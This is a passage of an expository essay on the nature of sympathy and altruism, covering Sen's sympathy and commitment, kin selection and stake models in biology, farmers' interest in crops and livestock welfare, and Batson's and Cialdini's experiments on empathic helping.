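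Sen defines *sympathy* as concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, as when hearing about torture makes you sick. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, Sen calls this *commitment*. He first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than an available alternative. He then widens it to include acts that happen to be best for oneself, as long as that is not why one chooses them.

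*On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) points out that Sen's sympathy need not lead to action. If Nadia's aunt learns that Nadia has recovered from an illness and feels happier for it, she sympathises even though she did nothing to help. Peacock calls this contemplative sympathy and thinks it is Sen's basic notion. Sen says that sympathy relates the welfares of two people, and Peacock infers that it requires knowledge, so happiness at false good news does not qualify. On this reading, the mother who was glad to get the forged letter about her son at sea would not be sympathising in Sen's sense.

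Sen says that action from sympathy is "in an important sense egoistic", because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain, so helping them may serve the helper's own utility. On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy only if it makes another person better off, it makes the agent better off, and the agent would not do it without the prospect of that personal benefit. The agent then aims at their own welfare, though not necessarily at maximizing it.

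Suppose a driver stops to help a stranger change a tyre. The delay lowers her welfare by 3 units, and she expects the satisfaction of helping to raise it by 5, so stopping leaves her 2 units better off. Sen would ask whether she would still have stopped if she had expected the satisfaction to add only 2 units, leaving her worse off overall. If she would have driven on, she acted from sympathy in his sense, but if she would have stopped anyway, she acted from commitment. She gains 2 units in either case, so we cannot infer her motive from the gain.

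Sen's interpreters disagree about whether sympathetic action is egoistic. Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, takes Sen to mean that sympathetic people act to satisfy their own preferences. He objects that whether a preference is egoistic depends on what it is for, not whose it is. Butler made the same reply to people who said that all action comes from self-love. It is a good reply to the argument Schmidtz attributes to Sen, but if Peacock is right, Sen had a different argument. People who help only for the pleasure of it do have an egoistic preference.

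Peacock also discusses earlier readings of Sen's concept of sympathy. Elizabeth Anderson understood it as maximising one's own utility in a narrow, egoistic sense. Philip Pettit thought the sympathetic person favoured people whose welfare mattered to him in the same way as his own, and was not seeking a personal benefit. Daniel Hausman held that an action is sympathetic in Sen's sense only if the agent expects to benefit. Peacock replies that this does not settle what the agent is aiming at, since people can foresee a benefit without acting to get it.

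Hausman disagrees with Sen mainly about preferences. Sen wanted economists to recognise several notions of preference because he thought a single notion could not capture everything that influences choice. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) accepts that many factors influence choice but argues that economists should keep a single notion of preference and study separately what determines people's preferences. On this view, we can say that a sister prefers to stay with her ill brother, and then ask whether her reason is love, duty or hope of an inheritance.

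The sister is also a problem for Sen's classification. She sits up with her brother because she wants him to get well, and she would do so even if it brought her no comfort, so on Peacock's reading her action is not based on sympathy. But Peacock also says that commitment requires a moral reason, and she may not be thinking about morality. Sen recognises a kind of altruism in which another person's wellbeing "remains a separate concern". Peacock classes this altruism as commitment, but notes that it need not be concern for another's own sake, since someone might help only to obey God. The scheme therefore has no clear place for what most people would call acting from sympathy.

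### What a utility function can record

A utility function can represent some of the reasons why one person wants another to do well. If we describe outcomes by the landlord's money and how well Nadia is doing, his utility depends only on the money, so her success affects his choices only when it affects his income. The same is true of the selfish child. Economists can therefore distinguish caring about someone from merely profiting from them, provided they write the function for final outcomes and not for the acts that lead to them.

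Becker also used utility functions to distinguish motives for charity. Donors who value the act of giving as they value a new coat need not give less when the poor become richer, but donors who value the welfare of the poor should, because the poor then need less help. Becker cites a study by Schwartz of American giving between 1929 and 1966 that supports this prediction. He adds that donors who care about recipients' welfare, as the recipients see it, will be content to give money, whereas donors who care about particular goods will restrict their gifts, for example by refusing to let a beggar spend them on drink.

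Such evidence shows which facts about the poor affect donors' choices, but not whether donors want the poor to be better off as an end in itself. Someone who gave only to relieve the discomfort of seeing poverty would also give less as poverty declined.

We can sometimes separate these motives by describing outcomes more fully. In the earlier example of the mother whose son is at sea, she might want only to feel glad, or she might want her son to be safe and also enjoy knowing that he is. The following invented utilities illustrate the two cases.

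| Outcome | Mother who wants only gladness | Mother who wants her son's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Son safe, and she believes it | 10 | 15 |
| Son safe, but she believes he drowned | 0 | 10 |
| Son drowned, but she believes he is safe | 10 | 5 |
| Son drowned, and she believes it | 0 | 0 |

A function of the son's safety alone would rank outcomes the same way for both mothers. Adding belief to the function shows that the first mother's ranking depends on her belief and the second's mostly on the facts. Leibniz's definition of love as delight in another's happiness fits both mothers when the son is safe and they know it, so telling them apart requires the two middle rows.

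Even a detailed utility function leaves out some of the reasons for a person's preferences. A friend who loves a patient and a doctor who thinks she has a duty to want him to be well might rank every possible outcome in the same order. The function also doesn't show how a preference began. Schmidtz argues that people have self-interested reasons to develop concern for others, because it gives them more to live for, but that this works only if they come to value other people's welfare for its own sake. Once they do, their utility functions could be the same as those of people who had always cared.

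The word "utility" is ambiguous in the same way as "self-interest", since it can mean a person's own wellbeing or whatever the person prefers. If it means wellbeing, nobody who maximises Becker's function ever makes a sacrifice overall. If it means preference, the function doesn't specify who benefits. Edgeworth avoided the ambiguity by using two quantities, P for X's own utility and P + λΠ for what X tries to maximise. When Nadia's aunt pays for the move, P falls by 300 and P + λΠ rises by 200, so giving only the 200 as the aunt's utility would make the gift look like a gain to her.

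## Shared stakes in evolution and on the farm

Edgeworth's coefficient measures how much weight one person gives another's happiness. Since the 1960s, biologists have used a similar coefficient for animals, but it applies to offspring instead of happiness, and the animals need not feel anything. Some researchers think that human warmth and concern evolved to track shared interests of this kind. If so, the alignment definition might at least describe where sympathy comes from.

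### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection could favour animals that help others at a cost to themselves. Animals pass on their genes through their own young, but their relatives carry copies of many of the same genes. Selection can therefore favour helping a relative when

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* defines r as the chance that they share a given version of a gene, beyond the chance for two random members of the population. For full sisters r is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth.

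According to Horizons' *Nothing's for free* (2021), two extra young for a sister are worth one of one's own. Suppose a bird can either raise one chick herself or help her sister raise three more than the sister could manage alone. The three chicks count as 1.5 of her own, so selection favours helping. Three extra chicks for a cousin would count as only 0.375, so she would do better to raise her own.

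The rule does not describe motives. Worker ants raise the queen's young instead of their own, and we can explain this without supposing that they love her. Their help also depends on what the recipient can still contribute. According to *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, *Megaponera* ants do not help colony mates injured in raids on termite colonies if the injured ants are too old. The colony presumably gains less by saving an old ant, even though her wound is no less serious.

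The rule also doesn't measure self-interest in the sense of what makes one's own life better. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. This helps her reproduce, but it doesn't seem to make her own life better. Two animals can therefore have closely aligned reproductive interests even if neither benefits from the other's wellbeing.

### A stake in someone unrelated

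Animals also help non-kin. In *Cooperation through interdependence* (2005), the biologist Gilbert Roberts replaced relatedness in Hamilton's rule with a *stake*, s, which measures how much the helper's reproductive success depends on the recipient's. Selection favors helping when sB > C, where B is the recipient's gain in reproductive success and C is the helper's loss. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) gives an admittedly fanciful example. If a partner's survival would bring me enough food to raise 1.3 more offspring, saving her is to my advantage even if the rescue reduces my offspring by 1.2.

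Helping can benefit the helper even if the recipient never returns the favour. In *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, Barclay (2025) gives the example of animals that shelter under a tree. The tree grows leaves to photosynthesise, but the animals benefit from the shade, so they have a stake in the tree's survival. They would benefit from protecting the tree even though it could never detect their help.

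*Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) adds need to the model. If the recipient needs a meal ten times as much as the giver, sharing benefits the giver whenever the giver's stake in the recipient is above one tenth. The stake is negative between competitors, who gain from each other's losses. It can also exceed 1, for instance in an animal too old to breed, which may gain more from a relative's survival than from its own.

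A stake of this kind is instrumental alignment, so it shrinks if the partner is easy to replace. Barclay shows this with a model of two animals that exchange favours. Each favour costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and after each round there is a probability w that the partnership continues. If one partner is in danger, the other can pay a to raise that probability by Δw. If the partner is lost anyway, there is a probability f of finding an equally good replacement. Helping in secret then pays when

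(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c) / (1 − w) > a

Suppose that b is 3, c is 1 and w is 0.75. The partnership brings in 2 a round and should last four rounds on average, so it is worth 8. Help that raises the partner's chance of survival by 0.2 is then worth 1.6 to the helper, so a helper who gives up 1 to provide it still gains. But if the helper has an even chance of finding a replacement, the same help is worth only 0.8 and the helper loses by giving it, even though the partner is in as much danger and would benefit just as much. Barclay notes that such helpers may cooperate only when others are watching and switch partners when the old one really needs them.

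### Hunters, children and chimpanzees

Tomasello and colleagues use the stake model to explain why humans help one another so much. They propose that our ancestors came to depend on hunting and gathering together. A hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. Anyone who needs partners to get food has an interest in keeping them alive and well, even when nobody is hunting. Among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, hunters give their companions weapons, clear trails for them and carry their children. The companions repay this help just by hunting with them again, which benefits everyone.

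Much of the evidence comes from comparisons between young children and chimpanzees. In one experiment, a chimpanzee could pull in a board with food on it and open a door to let in another chimpanzee. When it could move the board alone, it did, and left the door shut. When moving the board took two, it would wait for the other chimpanzee or open the door. Like the farmer who sprays only when it is profitable, the chimpanzee was helpful only when it needed something from the other.

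Three-year-olds share rewards more equally if they earned them by working together, whereas chimpanzees share little however they got the food. Young children who get their reward first in a joint task also keep working until their partner gets one, which chimpanzees do not do. The children have nothing more to gain from the task itself, so immediate self-interest does not explain why they continue.

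They might still be acting on a motive that evolved because it kept useful partners well disposed, as Tomasello and colleagues propose. The experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because they compare living children and apes, not early humans. The contrast between the species is also not absolute, since chimpanzees sometimes help others get food, but only when they cannot get it themselves.

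### Whether feelings follow the stake

*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines *fitness interdependence* as the extent to which organisms affect each other's success in replicating their genes. It compares this to riding a Ferris wheel, where people in the same car rise and fall together, while people in opposite cars rise as the others fall. One of its examples is *osotua*, a system in which Maasai herders promise to give each other livestock in times of need without expecting repayment. This makes each partner less likely to lose everything in a bad year.

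They suggest that evolved mechanisms track this interdependence and that people experience it as love, warmth, empathy or friendship. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, claim more strongly that if A's reproductive success depends on B, A will feel warmer towards B, care more about B's welfare and have a stronger desire to help. But they add that these feelings track A's stake in B imperfectly. Aktipis and colleagues also warn that people can be wrong about their shared interests. For example, a leader who calls his recruits "brothers" may persuade them to die for a cause that doesn't benefit their families.

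Pleasant and Barclay, in *Mutual Cooperation Gives You a Stake in Your Partner’s Welfare*, tested whether people help more when they have a stake. Pairs of strangers played five rounds of a game online, for a few cents a round, in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Some players then had a chance to pay a few cents in secret to help their partner. In one condition, the payment raised the partner's chance of staying in the game from 10 to 90 per cent, and if the partner dropped out, the player's own game ended too. In the other, it only increased the partner's earnings. The supplement to the experiments reports how many players helped:

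| Earlier play | Helped to keep partner in the game | Helped to raise partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated in every round, experiment 1 | 82% | 53% |
| Both cooperated in every round, experiment 2 | 95% | 68% |
| Both defected in every round, experiment 1 | 39% | 33% |
| Both defected in every round, experiment 2 | 53% | 40% |

Players with a cooperative partner were much more likely to help when they would lose future earnings without that partner. After mutual defection, when the partner was worth little to them, the difference in helping was small and could have been due to chance. In a related experiment that Barclay describes, players were less willing to save a partner if a good replacement was available.

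But more than half of the cooperative players helped even when they had nothing further to gain. In the second experiment, 69 per cent of people playing a separate gambling game without a partner paid to keep a stranger in the stranger's game. These results suggest that a stake in the other person's welfare doesn't explain all such help, although the amounts were tiny and some players may have paid just to feel generous.

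The players also answered questions about their partners, and those who had helped reported more interdependence. It is unclear whether this connects the stake with felt concern, because the second experiment's questionnaire added together two kinds of answers. Some were about whether what was good for the partner was good for the player, and others were about whether the player felt good when the partner did well. An investor could agree with the first and not the second. *Fitness Interdependence as Indexed by Shared Fate* reports that answers to such questions fall into two related groups, which it calls perceived and emotional shared fate. People can evidently recognise a common interest more or less strongly than they feel it.

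Barclay suggests that the stake may explain why friends stop tracking who owes what. Two people who begin by trading favours come to have a stake in each other's survival, and eventually care deeply about each other. Like Gay's theory of learned attachment, this explains how concern could grow out of self-interest, but Barclay attributes the tendency to evolution.

### Evolutionary and psychological altruism

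In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguish two meanings of "altruism". *Evolutionary altruism* is behaviour that lowers an organism's own reproductive success and raises another's. *Psychological altruism* is desiring another's good as an end in itself. Either can occur without the other. A worker bee can be an evolutionary altruist without having any desires about others' welfare. A mother who loves her son for his own sake is a psychological altruist, even if her care leaves her with more descendants.

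Caring for children spreads the parents' genes, but this doesn't show that parents are selfish at heart. It explains why the motive to care evolved, which is different from what parents want when they act on it. Eating also helps people have descendants, but that isn't the only reason they eat.

Sober and Wilson argue that evolution probably produced parents who care about their children directly. Natural selection favours parents who reliably help when a child is in danger. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare only has to notice the danger and see what to do. A hedonist parent must also feel distress, or expect to feel it, and believe that helping is the way to avoid it. Either of these two extra steps can fail. If each works 95 per cent of the time, the hedonist will help in only about 90 per cent of the cases in which the other parent would.

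Sober and Wilson compare the two parents to bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Some find deep water, where there is less oxygen, by following the earth's magnetic field. Other things being equal, a bacterium that could detect oxygen directly would make fewer mistakes. They think a parent who cared about both their own pleasure and the child's welfare would be the most reliable, because one motive could work when the other failed.

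The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007) that the hedonist parent is unreliable only if the belief that helping brings relief is an ordinary belief, which new evidence could change. Such a parent might discover that whisky relieves distress with less effort than getting up to feed the baby. But evolution could have built in a belief-like state, which other evidence could not change, that helping is the only way to feel better. The hedonist would then be about as dependable as the altruist. Armin Schulz argued in 2011 that Stich's objections are not strong enough to defeat Sober and Wilson's case.

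The dispute is hard to settle by reasoning about reliability alone. Animals avoid fire because they evolved to feel pain from it, so an indirect motive can work very well. And if Stich's hedonist helps whenever an altruist would, selection would not favor either one for its reliability. The answer would then depend on which mechanism was easier to evolve or needed fewer resources to run, and nobody has good measurements of either.

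Defining sympathy as self-interest aligned with another's wellbeing faces a problem because parents do not aim at reproductive success when they care for a child. Consider parents whose daughter has an illness that will kill her before she is old enough to have children. Their reproductive stake in her has almost disappeared, and Hamilton's rule would favour turning their attention to her healthy brother. Yet such parents commonly nurse the sick child with great devotion. A biologist can explain this by saying that parental love evolved because it usually helped children survive to have children of their own. That is a good explanation, but it implies that the love can continue without the stake.

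### What the farmer's stake is in

Lee, Hare and Blossey (2024), in *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans*, illustrate positive fitness interdependence with wheat farmers, who are more likely to look after their crop because their livelihoods depend on it. To study how people regard other species, Lee and colleagues asked 651 American adults about wild plants and animals such as oaks, deer and wasps. One scale measured how far respondents thought their own fate was tied to the species, and another measured their moral concern for it. The team developed the two scales separately so that researchers could test whether shared fate predicts concern, which would need no testing if concern were simply a shared stake.

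Wheat has benefited from farming if we count copies of its genes. It began as a wild grass in the Near East and now covers more than 200 million hectares. But the success of wheat as a whole can conflict with that of a particular plant, as the crop scientist R. Ford Denison explains in *Darwinian Agriculture* (2012). A tall plant gets more light and shades its neighbours, so natural selection tends to favour height. But a plant that puts more material into its stem has less for grain, and if every plant grows taller, none gains an advantage.

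Suppose each plant in a field of short wheat produces 100 grains, and each plant in a field of tall wheat produces 70. A single tall plant among short ones captures extra light and produces 120, while its neighbours fall to 90. Selection would favour the tall plant, but the farmer wants a field of only short ones. Breeders in the 1960s greatly increased harvests with short varieties of wheat and rice. In trials from that period, short rice yielded more than tall rice when each grew separately, but tall rice crowded out short rice when they grew together.

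The farmer's interest is therefore in the yield of the field, and he will sacrifice individual plants for it. A gardener likewise pulls up healthy carrot seedlings to make room for the rest. If her sympathy for each carrot were proportional to her interest in it, it would depend on how far apart she had sown the seeds.

### McInerney's curve

With livestock, there is much less doubt that the individual has wellbeing. In *Animal Welfare, Economics and Policy* (2004), the agricultural economist John McInerney discusses a curve he drew relating animals' welfare to the output farmers get from them. At first, welfare and output rise together, because animals given food, shelter and veterinary care are healthier and more productive than those left to fend for themselves. After a certain point, farmers can get more output only by methods that make the animals worse off, such as crowding them or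 breeding them to grow faster. Welfare then falls as output continues to rise, until the animals can produce no more.

Suppose a farmer could keep the same flock in three ways. If neglected, the flock would score 40 for welfare and earn £4,000. If well fed and well housed, it would score 80 and earn £8,000. If crowded into a smaller shed, it would score 50 and earn £10,000. A farmer who cared only about income and a farmer who cared only about the birds would both choose good food and housing over neglect, but only the first would crowd them. Their motives can therefore be distinguished when lowering welfare raises income, as it does in much of modern farming.

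Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, show how far a farmer's interest and an animal's wellbeing can diverge. According to the National Chicken Council, a trade association, American broilers took 112 days to reach 2.5 pounds in 1925 and now reach about 6.5 pounds in 47 days. Their average gain has risen from about 10 grams a day to about 63. In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority recommended a limit of 50 grams a day to protect the birds' welfare.

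Fast growth strains chickens' legs. In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles and colleagues assessed 51,000 birds in British flocks at an average age of 40 days and found that 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk. Breeders have since selected for stronger legs, so these percentages may not hold today, but they show how much lameness farmers could accept and still make a profit.

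A farmer can profit from a lame bird because it may still reach its selling weight. Suppose 10,000 fast-growing birds earn 50p each, but 300 die, and each death costs the farmer £2 on top of the lost 50p. He makes £4,250. With 10,000 slower-growing birds, he earns 35p each and loses 100 at the same £2 each, so he makes £3,265. He has an interest in preventing deaths and would pay for a cheap treatment that did so, but he has a larger interest in keeping the fast-growing breed, even though it causes more deaths.

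Breeding can also increase the care that animals need. *What does it mean to care in industrial agriculture?* (Mincytė et al., 2025) notes that genetic selection has made animals' bodies more fragile, so new technology is needed to keep them going. A farmer may therefore watch a high-yielding herd more closely than his grandfather watched a hardier one, although the animals are no better off.

### What farmers mean by care

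Some farmers describe their work differently from the economic model. *Human-animal interactions as perceived by Austrian pig farmers* (Darnhofer and Kager, 2025) reports interviews with 43 farmers who kept between 150 and 2,000 pigs for fattening. Most tried to speak softly, move slowly and keep to a routine to avoid frightening the animals. Some saw the pigs mainly as a source of income, while others thought of them almost as partners, because neither could keep the family farm going without the other. Many became attached to their pigs, although each batch stayed for only three or four months.

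The farmers explained the partnership by a stake in the farm that they shared with the pigs, so calling the pigs partners does not by itself show concern for the pigs' own sake. The pigs also share that stake only briefly, since the farmer is fattening them to be eaten, as Thrasymachus said of the shepherd and his sheep. A farmer's attachment to a pig is better evidence of such concern, because the farmer could get the same price without becoming fond of it.

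The farmers who are fond of their pigs still send them to slaughter. Their affection may still be real, but it does not outweigh a year's income. Hötzel, Nogueira and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretive Summary*, similarly conclude that farmers in general recognise that animals' emotions and natural behaviour matter, but tend to put productivity and health first in practical decisions.

Attitudes may nevertheless affect how animals fare. Gebert and Kuhne (2025), in *Welfare, behavior, and housing conditions of pigs*, compared German farmers who had a utilitarian attitude towards their pigs with those who had an emotional one. The first group's pigs had more health problems and showed more abnormal and defensive behaviour. Perhaps fond farmers notice trouble earlier, or do things for their pigs that bring no profit. But the study found a correlation, and the pigs' condition could instead affect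 the farmers' attitudes, since it is easier to grow fond of healthy, friendly pigs than of sick, defensive ones.

Some growers speak of plants this way too. Mincytė and colleagues describe an urban farm in Lithuania where the older growers regard their tomatoes as kin. They keep the beds tidy and free of weeds, and hope for a large harvest. The younger growers care less about the plants or the harvest than about climate change and their own wellbeing, and prefer a messier plot even if it produces less. The older growers have more at stake in the tomatoes and also speak of them more warmly, as we would expect if sympathy is aligned self-interest. We would have to see how they treat a plant that will never bear fruit to find out whether their warmth is more than self-interest.

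Darnhofer and Kager suggest that talking openly about emotions could reassure Austrian pig farmers who are unsure whether it is "professional" to show them. Farmers don't need such reassurance about wanting pigs to gain weight, so interest and attachment also differ in practice.

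## Experiments on why people help

Interviews can't settle why people look after others, because a farmer who wanted only the income could describe his pigs as fondly as one who cared about them. Psychologists have therefore run the separation test in the laboratory, by setting participants' own interests against another person's wellbeing.

The American psychologist Daniel Batson has done the most influential work of this kind, defending his *empathy-altruism hypothesis*. He uses "empathy" or "empathic concern" to mean feeling compassionate, tender or warm towards someone in need, which other writers call sympathy. He contrasts it with *personal distress*, feeling upset or alarmed oneself. Batson and Shaw (1991) say in *Evidence for Altruism* that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person it is felt for. A link between empathy and helping is not enough to support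 this claim. As Clarke told Hutcheson, a feeling is not a desire, and someone who feels tenderly towards a sufferer may still help in order to feel better.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and four colleagues asked 44 female psychology students to watch another student work under unpleasant conditions. Each participant thought she was watching "Elaine" live on closed-circuit television, but Elaine was working with the researchers, who had recorded the scene in advance.

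On the tape, Elaine received electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task, and she clearly found them hard to bear. After the second trial, she told Martha, the assistant, that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks. Martha suggested that the participant watching might change places with Elaine, and the experimenter then asked the participant if she would.

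The researchers told some participants that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, they showed each participant a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. The answers either closely matched the participant's own from some weeks earlier or differed sharply from them. Dennis Krebs had found in 1975 that people react more strongly to the pain of someone who seems similar to them, and are more willing to make sacrifices to help that person.

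The share of participants who agreed to take Elaine's place was as follows:

| | Elaine seemed different from the participant | Elaine seemed similar to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Participant could leave | 18% | 91% |
| Participant had to keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Suppose a participant wants only to end her own distress. Watching eight more trials would cause her 8 units of discomfort, and taking the shocks herself would cause 5. She takes Elaine's place if she has to stay, but she leaves if she can, because leaving causes her no discomfort. Suppose she then feels closer to Elaine, which doubles the discomfort of watching to 16. This gives her a stronger reason to help if she has to stay, but she still leaves if she can, because leaving still causes her no discomfort.

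Participants who thought Elaine was different from them behaved much as this reasoning predicts. But of the eleven who thought she was similar and could have walked out, ten offered to take the shocks. A wish to end their own distress does not seem to explain this. The groups were so small that the difference between 82 and 91 per cent is one person.

The interests of the participants who had to keep watching were instrumentally aligned with Elaine's, because her relief would also have spared them from watching her suffer. The alignment definition therefore counts all of them as sympathetic. But when the researchers let other participants leave, most of those who thought Elaine was different from them did, just as the insured farmer let the blight spread once it could no longer hurt him financially.

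### Whether leaving ends the distress

Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments on this question. In one, Miho Toi and Batson (1982) played students a recording about Carol, who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen far behind in their course. Some students expected to see her in class in a wheelchair, while others expected her to study at home. Students who had imagined Carol's feelings were about as willing to help in both cases. Students who had listened objectively were much less willing to help if they did not expect to see her.

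The pattern changed in an experiment where the researchers said the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even participants who reported considerable empathy were less likely to help if they could leave. This suggests that the concern people feel for a stranger in a laboratory is limited. It does not show that empathy never produces concern for another's own sake, because such concern, like the second farmer's for her plants, may be too weak to outweigh a large sacrifice.

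A more serious difficulty is that leaving the room may not end the distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches to altruism observes that if you left your mother in grave distress, you would expect to be troubled afterwards. Perhaps participants with high empathy expected to keep thinking about Elaine. If leaving would have relieved only 6 of a participant's 16 units of discomfort, she would have been left with 10, whereas taking the shocks would have meant only 5. Egoism could then explain the results in the table.

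Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this explanation in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to put the person in need out of their minds. They found that empathy was still associated with more helping when participants expected to forget fairly easily. Hutcheson had raised the same possibility by imagining that God offers to erase our memory of a friend's misery.

### Disapproval, guilt and mood

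People may also help because they fear what others will think if they don't. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues examined this motive in 1986. Participants read two notes from "Janet Arnold", a first-year student from another state who was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. Some tried to imagine how Janet felt, while others read the notes objectively and concentrated on how she expressed herself. All then had an unexpected chance to join a study of long-term relationships, in which they would meet Janet and try to become her friend.

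Some participants believed that nobody would know if they refused, because they returned their answers in sealed envelopes and the invitation promised that Janet would hear about it only if they accepted. Others knew that the experimenter would read the notes and that Janet would learn of a refusal. In both situations, participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered to spend more time with her than those who had not. Fear of disapproval therefore does not explain why empathy increased helping.

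Guilt is harder to rule out, because people can feel guilty even when nobody else knows they refused. In 1988 Batson and colleagues gave some participants an excuse not to help by showing them that most people asked before them had refused. This made participants with little empathy much less likely to help, but had little effect on those with more empathy.

In another experiment in the same series, participants expected to have a chance to save someone from electric shocks. Some then learned that the person would not get the shocks after all. Participants with high empathy were about as pleased by this news as if they had prevented the shocks themselves. If they had wanted the satisfaction of being the one who helped, the news should have disappointed them.

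The psychologist Robert Cialdini suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987 he and his colleagues gave participants a harmless pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants could not expect to feel better by helping, and they helped less, even if they had imagined the other person's feelings. Batson and colleagues responded in 1989 with experiments in which some participants expected something else to improve their mood. Participants with high empathy were as willing to help when they expected this as when they did not.

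A 1990 study by John Dovidio and colleagues gives further evidence against Cialdini's suggestion. Participants took the perspective of a young woman with one of two different problems. This made them more willing to help her with that problem, but not with the other one. If they had only wanted to cheer themselves up, they should have been more willing to help with either problem.

### News of the other person's recovery

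The experiments on guilt and disapproval do not directly test constitutive alignment. If people help because others' happiness gives them pleasure, as Clarke thought, they should be less willing to help someone whose recovery they will never hear about.

In 1991 Batson and colleagues told some participants that they would hear how the person they helped was doing, and told others they would not. Participants with high empathy were no less willing to help when they expected no news. In two further experiments, participants learned how likely a person in need was to improve soon, then chose whether to hear about her again. People who want to share in her happiness should be more eager to hear about her when good news is more likely, but participants with high empathy did not show this pattern.

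These experiments are closer than the others to the case of a parent who provides for children after the parent's own death, except that participants who expected no news could still enjoy believing their help had worked. So the results are evidence against the claim that people help in order to see someone's condition improve, but not against the claim that they help for the pleasure of thinking it has improved.

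### Valuing another person's welfare

Imagining someone's feelings is not enough to produce concern for them, since a torturer may imagine his victim's pain accurately. To find out what else is needed, Batson and colleagues, in *An additional antecedent of empathic concern* (2007), varied whether participants took the perspective of a person in need and how much they valued that person's welfare. Taking the person's perspective and valuing their welfare more each separately increased empathic concern, which in turn increased helping. In a second experiment, the researchers varied only how much participants valued the person's welfare. Participants who valued it more were also more inclined to take the person's perspective, which partly explained why they felt more concern.

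In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson says that empathic concern arises only when we see that someone is in need and value that person's welfare for its own sake. The farmer sees that the wheat needs treatment but values its health only for the income, so on this account he lacks the kind of valuing that produces sympathy.

This account agrees with Butler that valuing someone's welfare comes first. A daughter already values her father's welfare, so she feels for him when he falls ill. But the two experiments do not show that participants valued anyone's welfare intrinsically. People might also come to feel tenderly towards someone whose welfare they value because it is useful to them, as Ruth did in the earlier example of marrying for an income.

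### Helping someone who feels like part of oneself

By 1997 Cialdini accepted that Batson had answered many of the selfish explanations, but thought Batson had missed another possibility. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues propose that when we are close to people or take their perspective, we see more of ourselves in them, a feeling they call *oneness*. If they are right, helping the other person also helps oneself. They call such help "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic, because they think the distinction between selfish and selfless loses its meaning when self and other merge.

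They asked 90 students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close family member, and to suppose that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would give, from none, through an apartment guide or a few hours of driving, to a rent-free home. They also rated their feelings. To measure oneness, the researchers showed them seven pairs of circles that overlapped more and more, and asked which pair best represented the relationship. They also asked how far the students would use the word "we" to describe it. The average scores were:

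| | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered (0 to 8.3) | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness (1 to 7) | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Students who felt more empathic concern offered more help, as Batson would expect. But among students who felt the same degree of oneness, those with more concern did not offer significantly more help. Oneness accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in help that the other measures could not explain, while empathic concern accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Cialdini and colleagues got similar results when they asked students about helping someone make a phone call, or about supporting two children whose parent had died. They conclude that empathic concern is mainly a sign of oneness and does little to cause helping.

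The students only imagined helping, so we don't know what they would have done. Cialdini and colleagues reply that their results otherwise resemble those of experiments in which participants could really help. A high score on the oneness questions also doesn't show that a person wants to benefit herself, because a woman who loves her brother for his own sake would probably choose circles that overlap a good deal and say "we".

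The example of the orphaned children makes the theory harder to accept. The students rated their oneness with the dead parent, but the help would go to the children. A student may take in a dead friend's children because of her bond with the friend, but it is hard to see how she benefits through that bond. Epicurus's dying request about his friend's children raised a similar difficulty.

Batson replied in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging* (1997), which describes two experiments about a young woman in need. Half of the participants imagined her feelings and half stayed objective. Some believed she attended their own university, and others a rival one. Batson and his colleagues measured merging with the overlapping circles, by asking participants how similar she was to them, and by comparing the personal qualities they ascribed to her and to themselves. Empathy increased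 helping whichever university she attended, and merging did not explain the increase.

In *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More than Superficial Helping*, Cialdini's group argue that Batson neither measured the nonaltruistic motives properly nor controlled for all the plausible ones at once. From new data and a reanalysis of earlier data, they conclude that oneness explains costly help and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help.

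The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that none of these measures shows that people confuse themselves with anyone else. A woman of 30 who saves money to be comfortable at 70 is looking after herself, because she and the older woman are the same person. Someone who marks two overlapping circles does not believe that she and her friend are the same person in this sense, and she would be deluded if she did. Cialdini and colleagues agree that people do not confuse their bodies or circumstances with those of others, and say that only their "conceptual identities" merge. But a student who gives an evicted friend her spare room loses the use of the room, however much of herself she sees in the friend. Any benefit to her must come from something else, such as her pleasure at the friend's relief, which again raises the question of whether she is helping for the sake of that pleasure.

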